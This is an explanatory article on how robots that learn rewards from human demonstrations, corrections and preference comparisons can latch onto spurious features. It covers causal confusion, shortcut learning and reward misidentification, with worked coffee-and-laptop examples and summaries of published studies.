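# What a learned robot policy attends to: feature-based and concept-based explanations, and the problem of spurious features

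## What does it mean for a robot to attend to the wrong thing?

Many robots now learn what to do from people instead of from rules written by an engineer. A person demonstrates a task, pushes the robot's arm back on course, or picks the better of two attempts, and a learning algorithm infers what the person wanted. The algorithm can fit everything the person did and still infer the wrong goal, because the feature that mattered to the person occurred together with others that did not matter. The robot then relies on one of those irrelevant features, and the mistake may stay hidden until that feature no longer occurs with the one that mattered.

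Researchers often study the problem in a tabletop scene where a robot arm carries a cup of coffee along a planned path over a laptop. A person pushes the arm to the side because she wants the coffee kept away from the laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that the same movement also takes the arm away from the table edge, lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. If the robot learns to avoid the table edge, it fits the correction perfectly but has learned the wrong reason for it. The next time, if the laptop is in the middle of the table, the arm can stay well clear of every edge and still pass right over the laptop.

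Sometimes this happens because the robot has no way to represent what the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no measure of distance to people, so it registers only that the arm is closer to the table and learns to move closer to the table. In other cases the robot's inputs include the laptop, but the evidence doesn't single it out. Ngui and colleagues placed a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid next to the laptop, and trained four models only on guided movements of the arm. All four assigned the cost to the region where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than to the laptop itself. The researchers generated the movements themselves, so the result concerns what such data can convey, not how ordinary users would behave.

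### Policies, rewards and features

A policy maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A reward function gives each state of the world a number for how desirable it is, and a planner can compute a policy from it. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the tradeoffs between learning a policy and learning a reward function. A robot that imitates a person's policy needs no model of why she acts as she does, but it copies her mistakes and handles new situations badly. A robot that learns her reward function is more likely to handle new situations well, provided that its model of how she chooses is roughly right.

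The evidence comes in several forms. In a demonstration, the person carries out the whole task, for instance by moving the robot's arm through it by hand. In a correction, she changes part of what the robot is already doing. In a preference comparison, she says which of two attempts is better.

The word "feature" has three quite different uses in this literature. An input feature is a raw part of the observation, such as a pixel, an image patch or a joint angle. For example, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) uses 27 coordinates for the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, along with the orientation of the robot's hand.

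A reward feature is a function of the state that enters into the reward. For a coffee scene much like the one above, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists eight: the hand's distance to the laptop, its height above the table, its distance to the human, the tilt of the cup, and the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, which Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write as

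$$R(s) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$ and $\theta$ the list of weights. The reward of a whole trajectory is the sum over its states. Learning what the person wants then comes down to finding the weights, and a feature that is missing from the list can have no weight at all.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activations. The sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds these directions without labels, by learning to reconstruct the activations from a few directions at a time. Only some of the directions match a concept that people recognise.

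A concept is a property or object that a person can name and recognise across scenes, such as "laptop" or "cup upright". The reward feature "distance to the laptop" presupposes the concept "laptop". A single pixel is only an input feature, so a robot can receive every pixel of the laptop and still lack the concept, if nothing it computes from those pixels tracks laptops across scenes. Bobu, Peng and colleagues score a robot's representation by how closely a linear transformation of it can reproduce the person's, minus a penalty for each dimension it contains. The representation scores badly if it leaves out the laptop or if it includes a lot that the person ignores.

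### Attending as causal dependence

A policy attends to something, in the causal sense, if changing that thing alone would change the policy's actions. We can check this directly with a counterfactual test, moving the laptop while leaving the arm, the cup and the table as they are, and seeing whether the robot's path changes.

The causal sense needs spelling out because many current policies contain components called attention layers, which compute how much each part of the network draws on every other part. These policies include vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions and are usually built on a network already trained on images and text. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reports a result suggesting that attention weights are not a reliable record of what a policy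 depends on. The researchers penalised several VLAs during training for directing attention from the action-producing part of the network to the image. By the researchers' internal measure, language came to supply over 90% of the influence on the representations behind the actions. Yet one of the models, $\pi_0$, still followed a misleading visual cue instead of its instruction in 68% of test episodes on average, with large differences between training runs.

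Explanations of a policy try to get at such dependences without testing every possible change. A feature-based explanation scores input features by their influence on a decision, often as a saliency map, a heat map over the camera image. For the arm that learned about the table, the map might glow along the table edge. A concept-based explanation gives its account in terms that people have named: "table edge" counted for a lot in this movement, "laptop" for almost nothing. With the map, the viewer still has to decide what a bright patch stands for, which is hard where the laptop lies close to the edge. The concept account spares the viewer that guess, but it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to include, and "table edge" may well not be among them. (The terms are not uniform. Merker and colleagues use "feature-based explanations" for sentences in which the robot names a reward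 feature it is unsure about, such as distance to the laptop. On the definitions given here, those sentences are nearer to the concept-based kind.)

### Spurious features and shortcuts

The idea of a wrong dependence has a compact formal version. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, treat an observation as the product of many factors, among them the background, the camera position, the objects and the instruction. They call the factors that causally determine the right action $u$, and all the others $v$. For the right action $a$ it then holds that

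$$p(a \mid u, v) = p(a \mid u).$$

Once $u$ is known, $v$ adds no information. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the condition in this form and gives the example of a robot picking up an object, where the object's shape and pose belong to $u$ and the background texture belongs to $v$. In the laptop scene, the cup's position relative to the laptop belongs to $u$ and its position relative to the table edge belongs to $v$, as long as the person is indifferent to the edge.

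The problem arises when $u$ and $v$ are not independent in the training data, so that $p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$. Part of $v$ then correlates with the right action without being the reason for it. That part is a spurious feature. A shortcut is a learned dependence on a spurious feature, which makes the policy's actions change with $v$ even when $u$ stays the same. Causal confusion is the learner's underlying failure to distinguish the cause of an action or preference from what accompanies it.

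Suppose that in a hundred recorded scenes, the laptop is always near the left edge of the table and the person always steers the cup to the right. Both "keep away from the laptop" and "keep away from the left edge" fit every scene. Nothing in the recordings favours the first rule, so if a learner picks the second, the error can't be detected from its training data.

Policies trained on data with the same spurious correlation can differ in whether they rely on it. Gerigk and colleagues trained several VLAs on the same simulated demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. In 99% of the swapped episodes, $\pi_0$ attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one it was instructed to do. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did this, but that hardly counts as a success because it completed the instructed task in only 10% of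 those episodes.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

The standard way to check a learned system is to hold back some of the data at random and test on that. The held-back data come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same correlations. In the example of the hundred scenes, another twenty from the same kitchen would also show the laptop on the left, and both rules would again score perfectly.

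Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and location, so it had learned to use location. People would have expected it to use shape, but its score on pictures with the original layout could not have shown which of the two it was using.

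For this reason, researchers separate in-distribution tests, which keep the correlation between $u$ and $v$, from out-of-distribution tests, which break it. On a physical two-armed robot, Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA-V1, a variant of SmolVLA, to place a cup on a left or right target as instructed. In the training data, the green cup always went right, and the purple cup always went left with a blue towel in the background. The policy succeeded in 100% of trials with these pairings and in none with the pairings crossed. In every crossed trial, it reached for the cup with the arm associated with the colours in training instead of the one the instruction called for. When cup colour was the only cue, without the towel, the same architecture succeeded in 57.5% of crossed trials. With one training run per condition and twenty trials per combination, the experiment cannot show how often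 training would produce a policy that fails completely on crossed pairings, but it does show that a policy can score perfectly on in-distribution tests while ignoring its instruction.

### Two models of how people choose

To learn a reward from a person's behaviour, an algorithm needs an assumption about how her behaviour depends on what she wants. The most common one is the Boltzmann model, in which she chooses a trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

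$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}.$$

The sum runs over all the trajectories she could have chosen (for continuous motion it becomes an integral). The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the trajectory that is best by her own standards. At zero, the model describes a person who acts at random, and at infinity, one who never errs (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*).

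Say there are three paths for the coffee, one wide of the laptop, one along its rim and one straight across it, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The person takes the wide path with probability 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67, the rim path with 0.24 and the path across the laptop with 0.09. With $\beta = 3$ the probability of the wide path rises to 0.95.

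The learner uses the formula in reverse to work out which rewards would make the choice of the wide path likely. A person with no preference among the three paths would have taken it with probability 0.33, so one such demonstration roughly doubles the odds of the laptop-avoiding reward relative to indifference. For a correction, the options are the pushes she could have given, each of which would change the robot's current path. The 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues adds a penalty for effort, on the assumption that people do not push harder than they need to.

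Preference comparisons call for the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

With rewards 2 and 1, this gives 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference matters. The two models are closely related. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses one formula for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, which divides the exponentiated reward of the chosen option by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the options. A comparison is the case with two options.

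Features affect both formulas only through the total reward, which allows a spurious feature to be given weight. If distance from the laptop and distance from the table edge rise and fall by the same amounts across all the available paths, shifting weight from one to the other changes none of the probabilities, so the robot can't distinguish them however many such choices it sees. If the robot's list of reward features doesn't include the laptop, it can change only the weight on the table edge.

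## Why does a robot that lacks the concept of a laptop learn about the table instead?

A robot can learn about the table instead of the laptop for two reasons. In the first case, it works from a fixed list of reward features that doesn't include distance to the laptop. The concept is missing, so the robot learns about the table, which is on the list and changed when the person pushed the arm. In the second case, the robot learns from raw input that includes the laptop's position, so it could represent the laptop, but the laptop stood in the same spot in every training scene. The concept is then ambiguous, because "near the laptop" and "near that part of the table" fit the data equally well. Both robots make the same mistake when somebody moves the laptop, but they need different remedies.

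### One push, with the laptop missing from the list

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive a rule for learning from a push while the robot is still carrying out its task. The push displaces the arm at one point of its planned path $\xi_r$. The algorithm spreads that displacement smoothly over the rest of the path, keeping the start and the goal fixed, and treats the resulting path $\xi_h$ as the one the person would have preferred. Let $\Phi$ stand for the feature totals along a path. Under an approximate version of the Boltzmann model, the log-probability of the push grows with $\theta \cdot (\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r))$, the margin by which the bent path outscores the planned one. The rule maximises this margin minus a penalty, $\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2 / 2\alpha$, for moving the weights away from their current values $\hat\theta$.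 Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big).$$

A feature gains weight if the push raised it and loses weight if the push lowered it. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much.

Suppose the robot knows two features, both scaled from 0 to 1: distance to the table, meaning the cup's height above the tabletop, and path efficiency. It starts with weights of 0 and 1, so it takes the most direct path, which runs low over the laptop. The person pushes the arm up and away. The push changes the two features by (+0.3, −0.1). With a step size of 1, the weight on table distance rises by 0.3, from 0 to 0.3, and the weight on efficiency falls from 1 to 0.9. Say the robot can now choose among three paths:

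| Path | Distance to table | Efficiency | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and direct, over the laptop | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| High, over the laptop | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 1.005 |
| Low, around the laptop | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.825 |

The robot switches to the high path, which still crosses the laptop. The path around the laptop, which would have satisfied her, now ranks last. If she takes the laptop away, none of the numbers change, and the robot carries the cup high over an empty table. If she moves the laptop to another corner, the robot follows the same high path, and the cup passes over the laptop only by chance. Another push can only change the same two weights. This resembles omitted-variable bias in regression, where leaving out a variable that matters shifts its influence onto the variables correlated with it.

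The rule works well when the list contains the right feature. In one simulation by Losey and colleagues, the robot's features were path length and the laptop, and after four corrections it kept clear of the laptop by itself. They also had ten people correct a real arm in three tasks, including keeping a cup from passing over a laptop. The participants used less force and spent less time correcting the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it yielded and then returned to its old path. In each task the robot already had the feature that the participants needed to correct, and the researchers list this assumption as a limitation.

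The 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues gives an example in which the assumption fails. A person pushed the robot to keep a coffee mug upright, but the robot could represent only its distance to the table. Although the person had expressed no preference about the table, the ordinary update rule changed the weight on table distance in response to the pushes, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

### Updating one feature at a time

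Even when the list is complete, a push usually changes more than the person intended. Someone who presses the robot's arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the robot should assume each correction concerns a single feature and update only that feature's weight. In the fuller account by Losey and colleagues, the algorithm predicts, for each feature, how the feature totals would shift if the person wanted to change only that feature's weight. It then picks the feature whose predicted shift best matches the observed one. Computing those shifts takes too long during a movement, so in practice the algorithm picks whichever feature changed the most. This makes sense only if the features are on comparable scales.

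The researchers first tested the rule on simulated people, each of whom wanted the cup closer to the table and didn't care about its distance from her body. When her corrections were exact, updating one weight or all of them gave the same result. When they were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards her, she had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average if it updated every weight, and in 3.56 if it updated one. When the robot updated every weight, she spent part of her effort undoing what she had taught it by accident.

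The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected an arm that carried a cup too high, and in one of the two tasks also at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule brought the learned reward closer to the intended one. When only the table weight was wrong, the rule preserved the cup's orientation, which was already right, but left the cup at a significantly worse distance from the table than the ordinary rule did. Participants rated the one-feature robot as less likely to learn something they then had to undo. The two methods didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed.

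In the coffee example, the largest change is the +0.3 in table distance, so the one-feature rule raises that weight to 0.3 and leaves efficiency at 1. The high path over the laptop then scores 1.09, the low direct path 1.06 and the path around the laptop 0.91, so the robot makes the same choice as before. The rule prevents the unwanted drop in the efficiency weight, but the main error remains because the rule can only pick a feature on the list.

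The rule can also go wrong when the laptop is on the list. If a push happens to change the distance to the table more than the distance to the laptop, the rule gives the whole update to the table, whereas the ordinary rule would have given some of it to the laptop.

### Estimating whether the list can explain a person's input

A robot with a fixed list of features could at least detect when nothing on the list explains what a person does. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues detect this using $\beta$, the number in the Boltzmann model that measures how reliably a person picks the best option. Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but this method estimates it along with the weights and treats it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain the person's input.

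Suppose that some choice of weights gives three paths the rewards 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier coffee example. If a person takes the path with reward 2, her choice supports a high $\beta$. If she takes the path with reward 0, her choice supports a $\beta$ of zero, because the probability of that choice falls from 0.33 at $\beta = 0$ to about 0.002 at $\beta = 3$. When her choice looks poor under every possible set of weights, the estimate of $\beta$ is low for all of them, which suggests that the list is missing something.

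A low estimate of $\beta$ also limits how much the robot wrongly learns from her choice. At $\beta = 0$, her choice is equally probable under every set of weights, so it is no evidence for any of them and the robot keeps the weights it had. Doubling all the weights and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the researchers compare only weight vectors of length one.

For full demonstrations, the calculation can run after the person has finished. The researchers used a grid of 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100, with 1,500 sampled paths standing in for all the paths a person could have taken. A physical correction calls for an answer while the arm is still moving, so they derived a faster estimate from the person's effort. Let $u$ be her push and $u^*$ the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. Then

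$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ the cost of effort.

If the only known feature is distance to the table, and the person pushes down with one unit of force and sideways with four, the weakest equivalent push is one unit straight down. With $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 3/(2 × 16), or about 0.09. If she pushes sideways with only half a unit, it is 3/(2 × 0.25), or 6. The estimate is lower in the first case because most of her effort went into pushing sideways, which the robot's only feature doesn't measure.

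To interpret $\hat\beta$, the researchers told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether the robot's list contained the relevant feature. From these pushes they learned how likely a given $\hat\beta$ is when the list explains a push and when it doesn't. The robot uses these likelihoods to compute the probability that its list explains a new push, then scales its update by that probability. If the probability is 0.1 in the coffee example, the weight on table distance rises by 0.03 instead of 0.3. The robot avoids learning a false preference about the table, but it stays on its low, direct path, so the cup still passes over the laptop.

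Twelve people took part in the user study of this method. The robot carried the cup too high in two of the four tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In each pair, the feature that participants had to correct was on the robot's list in one task and missing in the other. The researchers compared the feature values of the path the robot took with those of the path it should have taken. When the feature was missing, the gap was significantly smaller for the robot that estimated its confidence than for the one that treated every push as reliable (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the researchers found no significant difference between the two robots.

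Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence estimate. They didn't rate that robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is understandable because the method can't teach the robot the right lesson even when it prevents a wrong one. The objects stayed in the same places, so the study can't show how either robot would behave if they were rearranged.

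### When a known feature stands in for the missing one

The detector fails when a feature on the robot's list happens to fit the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues found this in a separate study, in which twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee across a laptop, from a shelf to a point just above a table. This time the robot's list included the laptop, efficiency and distance to the table, and the missing feature was distance to the person's body.

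When participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they had to keep it away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights, as the researchers had hoped. The researchers then repeated the body-avoiding task with the person in a different starting position, and the demonstrations fell into two groups. Some participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was again low. The others also kept well clear of the laptop. In a highlighted example from that group, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop.

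The mistake occurs because a high $\beta$ means only that some set of weights on the listed features makes the person's choice likely. It doesn't compare those features with ones missing from the list. Suppose three paths lie 2, 1 and 0 units from her body, and also 2, 1 and 0 units from the laptop, and she takes the farthest one. At $\beta = 3$, a reward for distance from the laptop gives that choice a probability of 0.95, the same as her real reward for distance from her body. The robot's wrong explanation therefore can't be detected from this choice, and the detector flags no problem.

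The same thing can happen in the original coffee scene, depending on which way the person pushes the arm to get it away from the laptop. If she pushes it sideways, the robot's table feature accounts for little of her effort, and the robot mostly ignores the push. If she lifts it straight up, the table feature accounts for nearly all of her effort, and the robot confidently learns to carry cups high.

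A longer list of features is more likely to include the one that matters, but it is also more likely to include a stand-in for whatever is still missing. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem for detecting gaps in a robot's hypotheses, and suggest that only larger and more varied human input can ease it. Their data give this some support. When they pooled all twelve body-avoiding demonstrations from the second starting position, the paths that ignored the laptop counted against the laptop explanation, and the robot's overall confidence was low, though still slightly higher for the laptop than for anything else. The faster estimate for pushes doesn't benefit from pooling because it evaluates each push separately, and two pushes can contradict each other even when each, taken alone, looks like an efficient way to change the distance to the table.

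The detector can also report low confidence when no feature is missing. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the tabletop at once and then skims along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration was therefore inconclusive, though all twelve together pointed to the right feature. Low confidence can thus mean either that the robot's list of features is incomplete or that its model of how people choose is wrong, and the method can't distinguish the two. A later system by Bobu and colleagues nevertheless asks the person to teach the robot a new feature when confidence is low.

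### A laptop that never moved

Designers can also drop the list and let a neural network learn the reward from raw input, such as the coordinates of the arm and the objects. The network can then use the laptop's position, along with everything else in the input. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. A robot that learns from raw input could instead infer that the person wants to keep the cup upright or prefers curved paths. A flexible network can represent all of these rewards, so it needs a lot of varied data to find the right one.

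Without variety, a larger amount of data doesn't help. Let $x$ be the position of the cup, $\ell$ the position of the laptop, and $\ell_0$ the spot where the laptop stood during training. Let $c$ be a cost that is high at short distances and falls to zero further away. Two candidate rewards are

$$R_{\text{laptop}} = -c(\lVert x - \ell \rVert) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{place}} = -c(\lVert x - \ell_0 \rVert).$$

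If $\ell = \ell_0$ in every scene, the two rewards are equal for every path the cup could take. Both rewards then assign the same probability to each choice the person makes, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for each scene and $1^{100} = 1$ after a hundred scenes. Which reward the network learns then depends on its design, its starting weights and how it is trained. The "place" reward may well have an advantage, since the network can compute it without using the laptop's coordinates.

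In the experiment by Ngui and colleagues, four models assigned the cost to the laptop's original location, which fits this analysis. In a simpler scene with no cup beside the laptop, all four learned the cost correctly from movements of the arm. The researchers found the error in the harder scene because they moved the laptop for the test. Training the models on more movements did not prevent the error.

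Bobu and colleagues had a related problem in their 2021 experiments with raw coordinates. They found it surprisingly hard to train on the positions of the joints and objects together with the orientation of the robot's hand, and they attributed this to spurious correlations between these inputs. They reported results only for networks that received either positions or orientations. This meant that people still had to judge which inputs mattered for each feature, which learning from raw input was supposed to make unnecessary.

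A scene with the laptop in a new place can settle the question quickly. Suppose the person chooses between path A, which avoids the laptop but crosses its old spot, and path B, which avoids the old spot but crosses the laptop. Under the laptop reward, A is better by 2. Under the place reward, the difference is −2. She chooses A. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of that choice is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.881 \quad\text{under the laptop reward, and}\quad \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \approx 0.119 \quad\text{under the place reward.}$$

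The ratio is $e^2$, so this one observation favours the laptop by about 7.4 to 1. If she makes the same kind of choice in three independent scenes, the ratios multiply to $e^6$, or about 400 to 1. A learner that started with equal odds on the two rewards would then give the laptop reward a probability of more than 99.7%. Even a learner that started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the place would then favour the laptop by about 4 to 1.

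These figures depend on some assumptions. If the person chooses less reliably, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the ratio in favour of the laptop is only 2.7 to 1 for each scene and about 20 to 1 for three. If the laptop moves by only a few centimetres, the two rewards hardly differ, and the ratio stays close to 1. If a mouse always moves with the laptop, the scenes rule out the place but not the mouse as the person's possible reason. The calculation also assumes a learner that weighs exactly two hypotheses by the rules of probability. A neural network trained on a hundred ordinary scenes and three unusual ones might not shift nearly as far. Still, the comparison explains why a few scenes that break a correlation can provide more evidence than any number that preserve it. Ngui and colleagues apply this idea by having the person move objects in the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed.

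A robot whose fixed list of features doesn't include the laptop's position learns much less from the same three scenes, because it can't compute the reward they support. If the laptop now sits under the highest part of the path, the person may push the arm down and around it, which lowers the weight on table distance that her first push raised. As the laptop moves, the weight rises and falls with her pushes but never captures what she wants. Varied scenes can help expose the gap, as the pooled demonstrations did, but the robot can't learn to avoid the laptop until somebody adds a feature that depends on where the laptop is.

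## What do spurious features do to a reward learned from human preferences?

The robot can use a push's direction and force to compute how the push changed every feature on its list, but a preference comparison shows only which of two attempts the person liked better. Each comparison supplies at most one bit of information, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes, and it supplies a full bit only when both answers looked equally likely beforehand and the person answers without error. If the robot could already predict the answer with 95% confidence, the answer supplies about 0.29 bits on average. Identifying one relevant feature among twenty candidates takes $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, so the robot needs at least five comparisons even if each one rules out half of the remaining candidates.

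As with the laptop that never moved, more comparisons don't help if two features always vary together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward that depends only on colour fits all her answers. Her reason would show that she cares about size. Some researchers do ask people for more than a choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features, and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) collects separate judgements on qualities such as speed and safety.

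### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose that colour and size agree in 95% of comparisons instead of all of them. Out of 1,000 held-out comparisons, the larger box is red in 950 and blue in 50. A reward that depends only on colour ranks the 950 pairs correctly and the other 50 incorrectly, so it scores 95%. Its accuracy on any set of comparisons is the share in which colour and size agree, so its accuracy drops to zero in a room where all the large boxes are blue.

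A score of 95% wouldn't alarm most designers, because a reward that depends only on size would also score about 95% if people answered 5% of the comparisons wrongly. To find the problem, a designer would have to score the 50 exceptions separately, so she would already have to suspect colour.

In principle, the learner could find the right answer from such exceptions in its training data, as it could from a few scenes with the laptop moved. But a network may never find it if colour is much easier to compute than size, or if training stops once the error is low.

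Hwang and colleagues tested learned rewards on simulated tasks in which an arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. They then swapped the colours. When the reward model's input was a list of state values, its accuracy fell from 98% to 54% on a picking task, but only from 100% to 98.7% on a pushing task. With camera images as input, accuracy on a pulling task fell from 100% to 5.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model ranked the smaller cube higher in nearly every pair because that cube now had the colour the larger one had during training.

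### Accurate rewards and failed policies

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warned that a learned reward may depend on features that correlate with the true reward without causing it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues systematically studied what happens when a robot is trained on such a reward.

They used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to label the comparisons and judge the final policies. To get attempts of varying quality, they took an expert policy and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. They formed 52,326 pairs from 324 attempts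 and trained a small neural network to learn a reward from them. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
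| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards favoured the worse behaviour, so the algorithm had not simply failed to optimise them. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward and −27 by the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 by the learned reward and 129 by the true one. The other two tasks had the same pattern.

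More comparisons helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but in Itch Scratching only from zero to 1.3%. HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, was an exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, its learned reward roughly agreed with the true reward about which policy was better. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a direct input to the network.

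### How optimisation turns a small error into a large one

For the Feeding robot, let $d$ be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward for distance is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. Most of the recorded attempts stayed in front of the face, where $-|d|$ and $d$ are equal. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 while $d$ is +10. The robot had learned a reward close to $d$, so it could raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

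In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed has no direct effect on the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the learned reward is closeness to the target, from 0 to 1, plus 0.05 times speed. If speeds in the training data run from 0 to 2, the speed term adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes which of two attempts ranks higher. But if the training algorithm finds a way to spin the arm at a speed of 40, the speed term alone is worth 2, twice as much as a perfect reach, even though the arm is nowhere near the target.

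Held-out comparisons can't reveal this because they come from the same recorded attempts. The optimiser searches for states with a high predicted reward, and some of the highest predictions are errors in states the recordings never covered. Tien and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between learned and true rewards in two sets of states. In one Feeding experiment, on the states in the training comparisons, a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165). On the states visited during reinforcement learning, the reward learned from noisy answers was further away (0.164 against 0.130). These differences are small and averaged over three runs, but their direction fits the explanation.

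The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked. When they penalised the policy for visiting states unlike those in the training comparisons, its performance got worse. They also ran 50 rounds of collecting new attempts from the current policy, labelling them and updating both the reward and the policy. The reward's held-out error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Training a policy alongside its reward can also hide a fault in the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some learned rewards could not train a new policy from scratch, and they recommend retraining as a test.

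### Irrelevant inputs and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues also varied what the reward model could observe. Reacher's true reward depends on the tip's distance from the target and the torque at the joints, but the model also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these distractors greatly improved the trained policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the model had learned the wrong function of a feature that does matter to the true reward, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

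Hiding a relevant input did more damage. With everything visible, one set of Feeding policies succeeded in 97.3% of trials (these runs went much better than those in the table, so the two sets aren't directly comparable). Hiding the information about the food from the reward model cut success to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward from preferences, not to perform the task. This is the preference-learning version of the missing laptop example from the previous section, with distance to the mouth in place of distance to the table.

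Even when all the relevant inputs are present, the network may fail to combine them. Scratching an itch means touching the right spot, moving the tool between contacts and not pressing too hard. The reward model's inputs covered all of this, but it still didn't learn it, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Adding a single input that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred improved performance sharply.

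### When the feedback itself is wrong

In the cases so far, the robot could learn the wrong reward even if the person's answers were correct. A different problem arises when the answers are wrong. Suppose a person compares two videos of a robot hand, and in one of them the hand hovers between the camera and a cup. From that angle it seems to be holding the cup, so she prefers that video. Because the appearance of a grasp caused her answer, even a learner with no causal confusion would learn to reward that appearance.

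The two problems need different remedies. The designer can separate colour from size by showing the person a large blue box. A second camera might correct the mistake about the cup, but more boxes won't if the person always watches from the same angle. Held-out accuracy doesn't help in either case, because answers collected from the same camera repeat the same mistake.
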